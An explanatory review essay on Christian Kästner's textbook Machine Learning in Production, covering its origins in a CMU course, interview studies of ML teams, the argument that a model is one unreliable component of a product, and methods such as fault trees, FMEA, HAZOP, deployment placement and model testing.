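# Christian Kästner's Machine Learning in Production: From Models to Products

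## The book, its readers and its reception

*Machine Learning in Production* is a textbook by Christian Kästner, an associate professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. MIT Press published it on 8 April 2025. It covers the work of turning a machine-learned model into software that customers can use and pay for. Kästner assumes that his readers can already train a model or write a prompt, so the book doesn't suit people who mainly want to learn how neural networks work.

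A model is a function learned from data, or a general-purpose model with a prompt, that returns predictions or other outputs. A pipeline is the set of automated steps that train, deploy, monitor and update the model. A product, which Kästner calls an "ML-enabled product", is the complete software around them. His opening example is an invented start-up that sells automatic transcripts of interviews and talks. The speech recogniser is the model. Automated retraining for each new field would be a pipeline, though the founders still do much of it by hand. The product also has a website for uploads, a queue, a way to take payment and, ideally, a way to detect outages. These terms are not used consistently in the field. In the chapter *From Models to Systems*, Kästner lists several other names for such products and notes that the job title "ML engineer" most often refers to work on pipelines rather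 than the whole product.

### From a course to a book

The book's material began as a course, "Software Engineering for AI-Enabled Systems", which Kästner and his colleague Eunsuk Kang first taught to 12 graduate students in the autumn of 2019. In *Teaching Software Engineering for AI-Enabled Systems* (Kästner, 2020), they explained that they thought the course was necessary because AI courses typically gave students a fixed dataset and concentrated on accuracy. Few covered how to update a model that people are already using, what to do when it is wrong, or what it costs to run. The closest they found to a textbook was Geoff Hulten's *Building Intelligent Systems*, and they assigned chapters of it throughout the course.

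Another drawback of a fixed dataset for this kind of teaching is that the students' predictions have no effect on it. Kästner and Kang therefore built a simulated film-streaming service. A hidden model, which they derived from a real collection of film ratings, represented each simulated viewer's tastes. When a viewer was about to watch something, the simulator requested recommendations from a student team's software, mixed them with a random sample of other films, and chose the film with the highest predicted rating after adding some noise and a small bonus for recommended titles. The students then received the viewing and any rating in a stream of events, which they could use for retraining. A team that recommended only horror films would probably lead its viewers to watch more horror. The instructors could also corrupt the data or shift its patterns to test how well each team's software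 coped. In five group assignments, the students built a first offline model, deployed the recommender, automated its updates and looked for feedback loops.

Kästner and Kang describe several problems with the course. Their 160,000 simulated viewers produced about 70 events and one recommendation request per second, far too few to make operating costs a concern, so some of the students' engineering trade-offs were superficial. They had planned to require background in both machine learning and software engineering, but students often had gaps in one or the other. Tools for fairness and explainability were mostly too immature to teach with. Their experience report covers one small class and does not measure what the students learned, so it is evidence that such a course is feasible, but not that its graduates build better products.

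The complete text was free to read online before the printed book came out. It is unclear when the first draft chapters went up, but Kästner dates his last revision of the opening chapter to 13 June 2024 and of the second to 9 August 2024. At least those two chapters are therefore more than two years old as of late 2026, and the field has changed a great deal since he revised them. In the introduction, he treats the move from training one's own models to prompting other people's as already well under way, predicts more such shifts, and says he has concentrated on lasting principles for that reason.

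The book's Creative Commons BY-NC-ND 4.0 licence lets anyone copy and share the text for non-commercial purposes, with credit, but publishing an altered version requires permission. Kästner donates all his royalties to the charity Evidence Action.

Kästner's book has 29 chapters in six parts. The first three chapters introduce the subject and include a short primer on machine learning for software engineers. Four chapters cover requirements, six cover architecture and design, six cover quality assurance, and three cover process and teams. The last seven cover responsible engineering, from version records and explainability to fairness, safety, security and accountability. The parts on architecture and quality assurance fill almost half of the roughly 480 pages. The safety chapter includes about two pages on the AI alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what people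 intend.

### Two kinds of reader

Kästner wrote for data scientists and software engineers, and he wants each group to understand the other's work. He describes data scientists as often having a research degree in statistics or machine learning. They work by exploration, frequently in computational notebooks (documents that mix code with its results), and judge their work by accuracy on data held back from training. Software engineers aim to deliver something a customer needs within a budget, and they trade speed against cost, security and ease of maintenance. He concedes that both descriptions are oversimplified. He also sees weaknesses in both groups. Many data scientists would rather not do infrastructure work, and software engineers who take up machine learning without training tend to try more data or deep learning whenever accuracy is disappointing.

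The example of the transcription start-up is meant to make the first group of readers uncomfortable. Its founder, a speech researcher called Sidney, has beaten the best published models on accuracy. But customers send noisier recordings than the benchmarks contained, and they lose patience after 15 minutes. Nobody dares to update a software library because something might break. One customer writes a blog post about barely intelligible transcripts of speakers of African American vernacular. The team cannot tell how well the model is working until somebody complains.

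In the chapter *Interdisciplinary Teams*, Kästner prefers "T-shaped" people, who have deep knowledge of one subject (the upright of the T) and know enough about neighbouring ones (the crossbar) to understand their colleagues' concerns. A T-shaped data scientist, for example, should know enough privacy law to recognise when a lawyer's objection is valid. Kästner objects to relying on people who can do everything, whom the industry calls unicorns, because they are rare and expensive and most products are too large for one person anyway. The book itself favours breadth, and a specialist may well find the chapter on their own specialty elementary.

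### The interviews behind the argument

Kästner opens with a figure from consultants that 87 percent of machine-learning projects fail. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar and Lewis, 2021) attributes the same figure to a 2019 VentureBeat article, whose headline is about data-science projects that never reach production. Never reaching production is not quite the same as failing, and a failure rate doesn't explain why projects fail.

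Their own study, written with Shurui Zhou and Kästner himself, is the better source on causes. They interviewed 45 practitioners from 28 organisations for 30 to 60 minutes each, and deliberately recruited most of them from outside the largest technology companies. They compared the answers with 61 relevant papers and showed the interviewees a full draft. Ten replied, and all generally agreed with it. The problems between data scientists and software engineers mostly concerned requirements, training data, and integrating the model into the product.

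Thirteen organisations built the model first and designed a product around what it could do, another 13 started from a product and asked for a model to fit, and two did both in parallel. Teams that began with the model neglected the rest of the system, and one set of customers liked the results but not the system's look and feel. Teams that began with the product could promise things no model would deliver, especially when they left the data scientists out of the negotiations. Model-first organisations could have unrealistic hopes too, and at one of them a project manager wanted to claim that there would be no false positives. Whichever came first, model builders received few requirements beyond accuracy and data security, and only two interviewees from model teams reported receiving a fairness requirement.

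Training data caused the most complaints. One data scientist received a spreadsheet with 50 rows and was told to build a model from it. Others trained models on data unlike the data the product later received, so good early results did not hold once the product was in use. Teams that hired their own labelling firms were happier because they had more control over quality, but vague instructions still caused problems. In one case, several firms working from the same specification disagreed widely about the labels.

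In 18 of the 28 organisations, the model team also handled deployment, sometimes with few engineers on the team. Vocabulary caused problems too, since "performance" could mean accuracy to a data scientist and response time to an engineer. Several model teams considered their job finished once they had measured accuracy, and in some organisations the product team had no proper plan for testing the whole product. Only 11 organisations collected any data on how the product behaved in use.

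Nahar and Lewis list the usual limits of an interview study and some specific to theirs. They spoke to few managers, no dedicated data experts and no clients, and in several organisations they interviewed only one person. Developers on government-related projects also declined to take part more often than others. Of the 45 interviewees, 23 worked mainly on machine learning and nine on software engineering, so data scientists' complaints probably feature more prominently than software engineers'. These counts describe only the people interviewed and not the industry as a whole. The study also predates the period when many teams stopped training their own models and began paying to use other companies'. Those teams have less training data to disagree about, but disputes over requirements and integration seem likely to continue.

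### Advice for teams

The interviews are fairly good evidence that the friction exists, but they do not test whether T-shaped people reduce it, so the book's part on process and teams is best read as informed advice. Besides the chapter on teams, that part has chapters on development processes and technical debt, the shortcuts that save time now but create more work later.

In *Interdisciplinary Teams*, Kästner starts by counting the pairs of people who might need to talk. A group of n people has n(n−1)/2 such pairs, so seven people have 21 and thirty have 435. Splitting the seven into a team of three and a team of four, with one representative each, reduces the number to 3 + 6 + 1 = 10. The split only works if the teams agree on an interface, a description of what one component offers the other that leaves out how it works inside.

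Kästner thinks machine learning strains this arrangement. Data scientists find out what is possible as they go, so the interface keeps changing. Qualities such as fairness depend on more than one component, so each team can assume that another is handling them. His example is a social-media company that wants to predict depression among its users. The model team could do a fairness audit and still miss a skew caused by how teenage girls use the platform combined with what the site records. He therefore wants each component to have a mixed team, and wants teams to deliberately notify the people a change will affect, though this takes more meetings and messages.

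Kästner argues that knowing a little about a neighbouring field helps a great deal, and he cites software security as a precedent. About two decades ago, companies tried to educate all their developers in security and met resistance. Short training worked better. It taught developers to recognise when security might matter and whom to call, while tools and mandatory sign-offs handled some of the rest. Kästner proposes the same approach for fairness and privacy. The analogy is reasonable, but an unfair outcome is harder to recognise than a break-in, so a developer with an afternoon's training may not realise when to call an expert.

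Kästner's other model is DevOps, the practice of giving developers and operators shared tools and joint responsibility for a running product. Developers do extra work to package and test their code, and in return they see it live within minutes instead of weeks. He acknowledges that the change is difficult. If a team automates its releases but not its tests, the main effect is that mistakes reach users sooner.

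### The course today, and the missing reviews

The Carnegie Mellon course now has the same title as the book. In *Machine Learning in Production @ CMU*, Kästner describes it as open to undergraduates and graduates with some programming skill and a minimal background in machine learning. It runs every spring and often in the autumn, and he shares the slides, assignments and an annotated bibliography under Creative Commons licences.

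The course now covers language models and agents (AI systems that take a series of actions with tools), but judging by one lecture, they have changed its examples more than its methods. In *Planning for Mistakes*, a lecture from autumn 2025, Kästner and Vasilescu (2025) show students a short program that asks a language model to rate the sentiment of each email, accepts only the answers −1, 0 and 1, and does the counting in ordinary code. They compare it with an agent that reads and sends email in a loop, and ask how anyone could contain such an agent. An exercise concerns a calendar agent that reschedules meetings when its owner is running late. The rest of the lecture is more familiar. It includes hazard analysis and fault trees, two older methods for tracing how a system could cause harm, which were already on the syllabus that Kästner and Kang described in 2020.

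No signed review of the book has turned up in a journal, magazine or blog. Booksellers' short descriptions of its contents don't replace a critical review, so any judgement of the book has to start from its argument.

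## The central claim: a model is one unreliable part of a product

In *From Models to Systems*, the book's second chapter, Kästner argues that a model is almost always one component of a product, that it will sometimes be wrong, and that the rest of the product has to handle its mistakes. The other chapters depend on this argument, which he develops by comparing three views of what a machine-learning project includes.

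### Three views of a project

The narrowest view is the model-centric one, which focuses on a fixed dataset and accuracy. Kästner and Kang had criticised this focus in AI courses, and Kästner finds it in much research too. It leaves out how people collected and labelled the data and how anyone will use the predictions.

Engineers took a wider view once they had to keep models running. Training a model in a notebook, saving it to a file and putting it behind a web server is fairly easy. Doing this by hand becomes tedious and error-prone when the data keep changing or the number of users grows, so engineers automate the steps as a pipeline, a practice the industry calls MLOps. Kästner values MLOps but still considers it model-centric, because a pipeline starts from requirements for the model and ends with an interface through which other software can request predictions. It does not cover where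 the requirements came from or what the other software does with a prediction.

The product view includes both of these questions. In the transcription start-up, the model is the core, since without it there is nothing to sell, but the other parts of the product still constrain it. Interface designers may want a confidence score for each word, and operators may set limits on memory and response time that rule out some models. The model's accuracy in turn affects how much customers will have to correct, and its running costs affect what the company must charge.

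Kästner's second example is a tax program with an added model that predicts how likely a customer is to be audited. The vendor might use the prediction to sell audit insurance. A rough estimate is probably good enough, but it is harder to find out whether the predictions were right, because the vendor doesn't see the audits. Kästner suggests offering free help with audits to give customers a reason to report them. He also suggests that when users try to open old tax returns, a pop-up could first ask whether they are being audited, though this seems more likely to annoy people. Either way, getting the data requires a product decision that a data scientist working only on the model could not make.

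Both arrangements are common among open-source products. For *The Product Beyond the Model* (2023), Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, including Kästner, started with 430,902 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, filtered them automatically and inspected about 4,000 by hand. They found 262 finished products for end users that contained a model, then spent 10 to 15 hours on each of 30 products. The model was the core of 11, a significant part of six and an optional extra in 13. A scanning app that turns photographs into text would be useless without its model, but a video-conferencing program could easily do without its facial-expression detector.

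The average product in this sample had 971,000 lines of ordinary code and 23,000 lines of machine-learning code. *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems* (2025) also found mainly traditional code in the 2,928 open-source systems it covers. This supports Kästner's description of what developers spend their effort on, but line counts are a poor guide to importance, because a few lines that call another company's speech model can be what makes a product worth having.

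### Whether better models make better products

Kästner's main evidence that a more accurate model doesn't necessarily improve the product comes from the hotel site Booking.com. In 2019, Lucas Bernardi, Themis Mavridis and Pablo Estevez described what the company had learned from about 150 customer-facing models. Some predicted whether a visitor was planning a family holiday or a business trip. Others selected which reviews to show, or adjusted background images and font sizes.

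The company tested its models in randomised trials, assigning visitors to the old or the new model and comparing a business measure such as the conversion rate, the share of visitors who book. According to Adrian Colyer's summary of the paper, *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), the team concentrated on cases in which the two models disagreed, because many visitors would get the same output from both and including them would dilute any difference.

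For 23 classifiers and rankers, the team then compared the gain in accuracy on stored data with the change in conversion rate. According to Data Science Central's *Surprise*, the correlation was −0.1, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. With only 23 points, the usual formula gives a 90 percent confidence interval of about −0.44 to 0.26, so a strong positive relationship is unlikely but a weak one is possible.

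The team offered four tentative explanations. A product may already have gained nearly all the value a particular prediction can add. Successive models may agree so often that too few visitors see different results for a trial to detect a difference. A model may also be trained on a substitute for the real goal, such as clicks. One model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a visitor was viewing. Visitors clicked, presumably to compare them, but so many near-identical choices seem to have put them off booking. Finally, a model that guesses someone's plans too well can be unsettling. Kästner mentions only this last explanation, which is the most memorable. The first two seem more ordinary, and the second implies that some of the gains were real but the trials were too small to detect them.

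Models were still important to Booking.com. Colyer notes that its machine-learning projects tended to bring higher returns than its other successful projects. The weak relationship concerns further improvements to models that already worked. Speed also mattered. When the company deliberately slowed its responses by about 30 percent, conversion fell by about 0.5 percent, so a more accurate model could lose sales if it was slower.

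Evidence from other companies is mixed. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019), a survey, found only a few reports in which tests on stored data had predicted the results of live trials or user studies. It recommended checking the relationship separately for each business. *Applying Deep Learning To Airbnb Search* (2018), by contrast, reported that ranking scores and bookings both rose over a series of models. The first neural network in the series left bookings unchanged, and its main value was to show that the new pipeline could handle live traffic.

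A newer case also suggests that accuracy matters. *Recommending Search Filters To Improve Conversions At Airbnb* (2026) describes a model that predicts whether a visitor who applies a particular search filter will book. It outperformed the existing system on stored data and in live trials. The engineers trained it to predict bookings directly, so it avoided the problem of optimising for clicks.

Companies have more reason to publish successes than failures, and all these examples involve recommendations or search, where a wrong answer does little harm. Customers of a transcription service are paying more directly for fewer wrong words. The evidence therefore supports Kästner's claim that accuracy gains need not help the product, but not the stronger claim that they usually don't.

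### Why Kästner treats every model as unreliable

A programmer writing a sorting function can specify the right output for every input. Nobody can do this for recognising speech or spotting a person on a railway track, which is why developers use machine learning for such tasks. Training fits a function to examples, and there is no full specification to check the result against. Sometimes it isn't clear what counts as a mistake, as when two listeners hear a mumbled word differently.

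In the chapter *Planning for Mistakes*, Kästner describes several ways models go wrong. Some rely on shortcuts and may label a dog as a wolf because there is snow in the picture. Early chess programs reportedly learned from grandmasters' games that giving up the queen leads to victory, when grandmasters give it up because they can already see a win. A model can also receive inputs unlike anything in its training data. Knowing these causes helps a team improve its model, but Kästner doubts that any team can find them all. He advises teams to assume that any single prediction may be wrong.

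He also warns against treating a model's mistakes as random. A model usually gives the same wrong answer every time it gets the same input, and its mistakes can be concentrated in one group of people. By contrast, engineers can estimate how often steel axles break, and each breaks largely independently of the others.

Suppose, in an example adapted from one of Kästner's, that a driverless train's detector encounters people on the track 1,000,000 times and misses 100 of them, so it is 99.99 percent accurate. If the misses were random, each person would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being missed. But if those 100 people were all the wheelchair users in the million, the detector would miss every wheelchair user and still be 99.99 percent accurate.

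The error rate can also change after release. The world may change, or an attacker may find a weakness and exploit it repeatedly, for example with a sticker on the platform that the detector mistakes for an obstacle. Kästner's rule is deliberately pessimistic and a sensible starting point for a designer. But to decide how much protection is enough, someone still has to estimate how often the model fails, for whom and under what conditions.

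### Remedies outside the model

Kästner illustrates the remedies with a smart toaster, an example he takes from Geoff Hulten's *Building Intelligent Systems* (2018). A model sets the toasting time for each slice, and sooner or later it will set one long enough to start a fire. More training data would make this rarer without ruling it out. The designer can add a few lines of ordinary code that cap the toasting time, a temperature sensor that stops the toaster when it gets too hot, and a thermal fuse that cuts the power. These safeguards should prevent a fire when the model sets too long a time, though the toast may still burn.

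Each safeguard has a weakness. A cap long enough for a thick frozen slice may be too long for a thin dry one. A sensor can break, or sit too far from the bread. The fuse works even if all the software has crashed, but it acts late and may then need replacing. They are useful together because a fault in one is unlikely to disable the others.

Human review is often the first remedy designers consider. A product can act on a prediction automatically, prompt a person to confirm it, or display it and leave the decision to the user. Prompts work if they are infrequent and the person has the time and knowledge to judge. When there are too many, people dismiss them without reading them. People are also poor at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right, so reviewers can miss the rare mistakes they are there to catch.

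Some products can let people easily reverse a model's mistakes. The owner of a smart thermostat can turn it back down, and a company that picks clothes for its customers can offer free returns. A marketplace that blocks a seller as a suspected bot can let the seller appeal. But a fatal train collision can't be reversed, and an appeal does little for a seller who has lost a week's income by the time someone reads it.

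Guardrails check a model's output or limit what a wrong output can do. An email program that suggests replies can filter them against a list of banned words, and a station can have platform doors that open only when a train is there. The word list will miss an insult made of ordinary words. A second model trained to recognise offensive language would catch more, but both models can be wrong about the same message. Kästner thinks the combined risk is much lower if the two models are largely independent and trained for different tasks.

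In the doer-checker pattern, one component acts and another checks the result. If a model sets a train's speed, a separate controller can measure how far the train leans in a curve and brake when it leans too far. The controller can detect this problem without calculating the correct speed. Many predictions can't be checked this way. For example, if software could detect transcription errors directly, there would be much less need for the speech model. The checker also needs a safe action, such as slowing the train, and has to act in time.

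Redundancy means having several components do the same job. In the constructed train example, adding a second detector of equal accuracy would reduce the misses from 100 in a million to one in 100 million (1/10,000 × 1/10,000) if the two detectors failed independently. But if both learned from the same pictures, and the pictures included no wheelchair users, both may miss the same 100 people. Radar or a thermal camera would be a better addition than another model of the same kind, but extra sensors cost money and need computing power.

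Isolation keeps a fault in one component from spreading to others, which is why aircraft designers separate the entertainment system from the flight controls. Kästner contrasts this with a US Navy ship on which a data-entry mistake caused a division by zero, crashed a central control component and forced a three-hour reboot. Separating programs doesn't stop a wrong prediction from passing between them as ordinary data, so the team also has to trace which components rely on the prediction. The book recommends methods such as fault trees for this.

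Many developers do little of this. Among the 30 open-source products that Nahar and colleagues examined, 21 used the model's predictions without further processing. Only eight had tests for their models, and only one monitored its model in use. There were exceptions, such as a subtitle editor that checks the text its models produce before showing it. The lack of safeguards is less alarming in the 23 products that only displayed predictions and left any action to the user. Kästner's advice is far from standard practice in open source, but the study did not measure whether products that follow it do better.

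### Whether earlier books had covered this

MIT Press says the book fills a gap because traditional textbooks explain how to train and evaluate a model and MLOps books explain how to deploy one, but neither focuses on building products that people find valuable. This is unfair to Hulten, whose book came out seven years earlier and has six chapters on connecting a model to its users so that the whole system achieves its objectives. He starts one of them by saying that "intelligence makes mistakes", and tells designers to work around them. Kästner acknowledges that the choice between automating an action, prompting the user and organising or annotating information also comes from Hulten.

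Chip Huyen's *Designing Machine Learning Systems* (2022) fits the publisher's description better. In *Overview of Machine Learning Systems*, she begins by defining the system broadly, to include the business requirements and the user interface as well as the algorithm. She also observes that most consumers might not notice an improvement in speech recognition accuracy from 95 to 95.5 percent, while a gain of 0.1 percent in allocating resources could save a large company millions of dollars. That is close to Kästner's point about accuracy and product goals. But most of her 11 chapters concern data, training, deployment and monitoring, and one covers the human side, so by Kästner's classification the book is mainly about pipelines.

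So the central idea was not new in 2025, and Kästner doesn't claim it was. His contribution is to connect it to established software engineering.

### General-purpose models and agents

Kästner developed the argument mostly around models that make one kind of prediction. In a paragraph on general-purpose models in his second chapter, he notes that developers increasingly combine several models and prompts with tools such as search. He treats this as a more complex pipeline, but it may be a bigger change, because it is less obvious where the model ends and the product begins.

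Prompts slightly blur the line between the model and the rest of the product. Kästner counts a prompt as part of the model, yet the product team writes and edits it much like code. Agents blur the line further. In the tax program, ordinary code determines when to call the audit model and what to do with the answer, whereas an agent makes many of those decisions itself when it chooses which tool to use next. A general-purpose model can also replace parts that used to be separate, for instance by summarising and translating a transcript as well as producing it. A better model may then improve the product in several ways at once, which was hardly possible with a model that chose hotel photographs.

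Even before agents, machine-learning code was not always cleanly separated from the rest of a product. Nahar and colleagues found that in 12 of the 30 products they studied, developers changed machine-learning code and other code together more often than chance would predict. In one speech-controlled game, the machine-learning code directly updated a button on the screen, so changing the button required changing the model's script. Developers could fix that design flaw, but they usually use an agent because it controls what happens next.

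There is still a good case for keeping the distinction, because a team that uses another company's model generally can't retrain it to correct its mistakes. Of the 30 products, 13 relied entirely on such models. Apart from choosing a different model or rewriting the prompt, these teams can only change what surrounds the model. However much of the work the model does, they still decide which files an agent can read, how much money it can spend and which actions need a person's approval.

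Kästner's remark about sandboxing, which confines a program to a restricted environment, is now out of date, however. In *Planning for Mistakes*, he suggests that sandboxing seems less relevant to models because they usually interfere with other components only by passing on wrong predictions. That is reasonable for a model that returns a label or a number, but wrong for an agent that can run commands or send email, for which a sandbox may be the most important guardrail.

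To test directly how much an agent's success depends on the software around it, researchers could change the tools, instructions and checks while keeping the model fixed, then change the model while keeping the rest fixed. Neither of the two studies of open-source projects ran such an experiment, and Nahar and colleagues excluded products for software developers, which leaves out coding agents. If changing the model mattered far more, teams that want a more useful product would have good reason to concentrate on the model again, though they would still need to limit what it can do when it is wrong.

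## Requirements, architecture and quality assurance

One of the book's running examples is a driverless train, like those on London's Docklands Light Railway. A model uses camera images to check whether anyone is in the doorway before the doors close. The developers have to decide what the doors must do, work out how the doors could still hurt someone, and test the result.

### From requirement to specification

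In the chapter *Gathering Requirements*, Kästner separates three kinds of statement. A requirement (REQ) describes what must hold in the world, in terms of passengers and doors. A specification (SPEC) describes what the software must output for a given input. Software has no direct access to passengers, only to camera images and sensor readings, so the developers also need assumptions (ASM) that connect those inputs and outputs to the world. The three should satisfy this rule:

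ASM ∧ SPEC ⊨ REQ

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ⊨ means that if everything on the left is true, the right side must be true too. A second rule, IMPL ⊨ SPEC, means that the finished program (the implementation) must meet the specification.

Kästner takes this distinction from Michael Jackson's 1995 paper *The World and the Machine*. Van Lamsweerde (2003), in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, applied it to a train whose doors must stay closed while it moves. The software can't observe movement, so its specification is to keep the doors closed whenever the measured speed isn't zero. This is enough only if the measured speed is accurate. If the speedometer stuck at zero, the doors could open between stations without violating the specification.

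Kästner and Vasilescu give their students the requirement that the train must not trap people between the doors, and ask which assumptions and specifications might fail. For a simple design with one camera and no other sensor, the three statements could be:

- REQ: The doors never trap a passenger.
- ASM: If someone is in the doorway, the camera image shows them. Nobody steps in after the camera takes the image. The door closes only on command.
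- SPEC: The software sends the "close" command only if the latest image shows nobody in the doorway.

Suppose a passenger is standing in the doorway. The image shows them, so the software doesn't send the command to close the door, and it stays open as required. But if the lamp above the door has failed, the image is nearly black and shows nobody, so the software closes the door on the passenger. The software has still met its specification, so a test of its behavior against that specification would pass.

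Once the assumption is written down, the team can question it. The team could install a second lamp, or change the specification so that the door stays open when the image is too dark, though this would cause some delays. The assumption that nobody steps in late is even weaker, since people do run for closing doors. A pressure sensor in the door would help with both problems.

Kästner's real example is Lufthansa Flight 2904, which overran a runway in Warsaw in 1993. The software had to prevent the pilots from using the thrust reversers in the air. It treated the plane as being on the ground if each landing gear carried at least 6.3 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The wheels slid on the wet runway and the wind kept the weight off one landing gear, so the software, working as specified, blocked the reversers for several seconds after touchdown. Kästner thinks wrong assumptions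 are a much more pressing problem than coding errors in nearly all discussions of safety and fairness, although developers spend more effort looking for coding errors. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but the door example shows why wrong assumptions are easy to miss.

A learned model adds another difficulty because no developer expects it to recognise a person in every image that shows one. The second rule, IMPL ⊨ SPEC, therefore fails from the start, and the first rule guarantees nothing for the images the model gets wrong. The team needs to know what else would have to fail before someone gets hurt.

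### Searching for failures, backwards and forwards

A fault tree starts with an accident and works backwards to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough. Kästner draws one for a person being trapped in the train door, which now has a pressure sensor as well as a camera. For this to happen, a person must be in the doorway AND the door must close. The door closes on them if the camera system AND the pressure system miss them, OR if an operator uses the manual override. The camera system can miss them because of a wrong prediction, a defective camera or bad lighting, and the pressure system can miss them because the sensor fails or the program that reads it crashes. Kästner advises against breaking "wrong prediction" down further, because developers can rarely say exactly why a model was wrong.

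A minimal cut set is a set of events that together are just enough to cause the accident. One example is a person in the door, a defective camera and a failed pressure sensor. If any one of the three doesn't happen, the other two don't cause the accident. There are six such sets of three events, since any of the three camera problems can combine with either of the two pressure problems. The override adds a set of only two events, a person in the door and an operator who closes it anyway.

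Designers can then add events to these sets or remove events from the tree. A second pressure sensor adds a fourth event, because both sensors now have to fail. But the second sensor doesn't help if both depend on the same program and it crashes. Kästner would therefore change the default so that the door stays open when the program stops responding. The counts below follow from the tree as described.

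| Design | Sets of two events | Sets of three | Sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and one pressure sensor | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Second pressure sensor added | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Door also stays open after a program crash | 1 | 0 | 3 |

A set with more events is not always less likely, because a single power failure, for instance, might disable the camera and both sensors. The tree would need a separate event for that failure. Engineers can assign a probability to each event and calculate the chance of the accident, but Kästner and Vasilescu don't ask their students to do this. The calculation would be difficult here because a model's mistakes are not independent random events.

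A team can also only draw a fault tree for an accident it has already thought of. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) instead starts from the components. The team lists each one, the ways it could fail, how each failure would affect the whole system, and possible ways to detect or prevent the failure. The door's vision model can miss a person, which may injure them, or report a person who isn't there, which stops the train from leaving. Letting a remote operator override the system is one remedy for the false alarm. In the fault tree, this override creates the shortest path to an injury, so a team that used only FMEA could fix the delay without noticing the new danger.

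FMEA has other limits. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that it considers only one component failure at a time, requires engineers to already know the failure modes, and can produce thousands of pages of worksheets.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) helps find failure modes. The team combines each component with guide words, such as NOT, LESS, LATE and REVERSE, and asks what each combination would mean. For the vision model, LATE could mean that it recognises a passenger after the door has started to move, and PART OF could mean that it sees a body but not an outstretched hand. Not every combination makes sense. It is hard to say, for example, what the REVERSE of detecting an obstacle would be. Some researchers have proposed extra words for machine learning, including INCOMPLETE and PERTURBED. Teams can also apply the words to training data and monitoring.

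Kästner says that none of these methods guarantees that a team will find every hazard, but he considers them better than unstructured brainstorming. That seems likely, though he doesn't cite a comparison. The learning goals for the course's 2024 lecture on planning for mistakes included fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP. But by autumn 2025, FMEA and HAZOP had become bonus slides, and students began with the first steps of system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which starts from the people affected and what each could lose.

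### Where a model should run

A train door's model should clearly run on the train, because the door can't wait for a mobile connection. Deciding where to run the models is harder for smart glasses that translate street signs, the example in *Deploying a Model*, the book's tenth chapter. The glasses need one model to read text in the camera image, another to translate it, and a third to track movement so that the translation stays on top of the sign when the wearer's head turns. Each model could run on the glasses, on a phone connected by Bluetooth, or on a server in the cloud.

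Delay largely determines where the tracking model runs. Displayed text that lags behind the wearer's movements can make them feel sick. The chapter suggests that a delay of 10 milliseconds might be acceptable, subject to tests with users. A Bluetooth round trip takes 40 to 200 milliseconds, so the model has to run on the glasses.

The Bluetooth connection also limits what the glasses can send to the phone. It carries at most 3 megabits per second, while even low- to medium-quality video needs 4 to 10. A high-quality photograph of 4 to 8 megabytes would take roughly 11 to 21 seconds to send at full speed. It might therefore be worth having the glasses locate the text in the image and send only that part.

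Translation is less urgent, since a wearer may accept waiting a second or two for a new sign. It could run on a server, which could hold a larger model and use text that other people's glasses have read from the same sign. But tourists often have a poor connection, so the chapter also recommends a smaller and possibly less accurate model on the phone or glasses.

The best place to run the model depends on how much cost, privacy and ease of updating each matter. The company pays for the computing on a server, while the customer supplies the hardware and battery on a device. Sending a server text instead of video reduces the privacy problem but doesn't remove it, because the text comes from whatever the wearer looks at, which could include a letter from a doctor. Running the model on a device creates a security problem, because people can extract the model and look for inputs that fool it.

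Developers can replace a model on a server without changing the app, but each customer has to download a model that runs on a device. If the app and the model update separately, some customers may have a combination that nobody has tested. This matters less for the glasses, where monthly updates would be enough. The chapter leaves open whether the text-reading model belongs on the glasses or the phone, because that depends on measurements of battery life and accuracy.

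### Testing the model

A model has no full specification, so in the chapter *Model Quality* Kästner prefers to ask whether it is good enough for its purpose. One wrong prediction is not a reason to reject the model, although one wrong result from an ordinary function is a bug.

Overall accuracy can hide a model's failure to detect rare cases. If one in 2,000 people screened has cancer, a program that always answers "no cancer" is right 99.95 percent of the time but misses every case. A door model that always reported an empty doorway could also score well. Developers therefore also measure recall, the share of real cases the model finds, and precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. Most models return a score, and lowering the threshold for an alarm usually raises recall and reduces precision. The best threshold for the door depends on how people respond as well as on the model.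 High recall seems to be the priority, but frequent false alarms would give operators more reason to use the override.

Faulty tests can also produce good results. Kästner reproduces an example in which the inputs and labels are random, so no model should do better than about 50 percent. The program picks the 25 input columns that look most useful, out of 10,000, before it separates the training data from the test data. This leaks a little information from the test data into training, which is enough to raise the reported accuracy to 76 percent. The door team could make a similar mistake by putting video frames of the same passenger in both sets.

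Measuring accuracy separately for subgroups, which Kästner calls slices, can reveal problems that an average hides. The door team might check wheelchair users, children and images taken at night, but it can only check the slices it thinks of. Results from small slices are also unreliable. If a test set has 20 independent images of wheelchair users and the model gets all of them right, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 14 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

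Behavioural tests check one ability at a time with data made for the purpose. For example, a test might check whether a model that rates reviews understands that "It isn't a lousy customer service" is not a complaint. For the door, testers could photograph the same scene with and without a person, or change only the background.

Developers can test a model without knowing the correct answers by checking invariants, which are relationships that should hold between predictions. For example, cropping the edge of an image slightly should not change the result. Developers can check this on large amounts of unlabelled data, and they usually measure how often it fails instead of requiring it always to hold. But a model that always reports an empty doorway would pass every time, so invariants can only supplement tests with known answers.

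### Testing everything around the model

Even a well-tested model can become unsuitable when its data change, a problem engineers call drift. Kästner gives the example of a fall-detecting smartwatch trained on data from one network of senior homes. Customers elsewhere may have plush carpets, which change the pattern of acceleration in a fall. On the train, drift might come from winter coats or new platform lights. Software can compare incoming images with the training images and warn of a difference in brightness. This comparison would not detect a change in the right answer, for example if the operator decided that the doors should also stay open for luggage.

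The pipeline can introduce errors without crashing. *Deploying a Model* describes training–serving skew, in which the training program and the finished product prepare the same input differently. For example, one might store an image's colours in the order red, green, blue and the other in reverse. The model would still return predictions, but they would be worse. The remedy is to use the same code in both places and store its version with the model. However, a mistake in the shared code would then affect both, and a test that only checks whether the two match would not find it.

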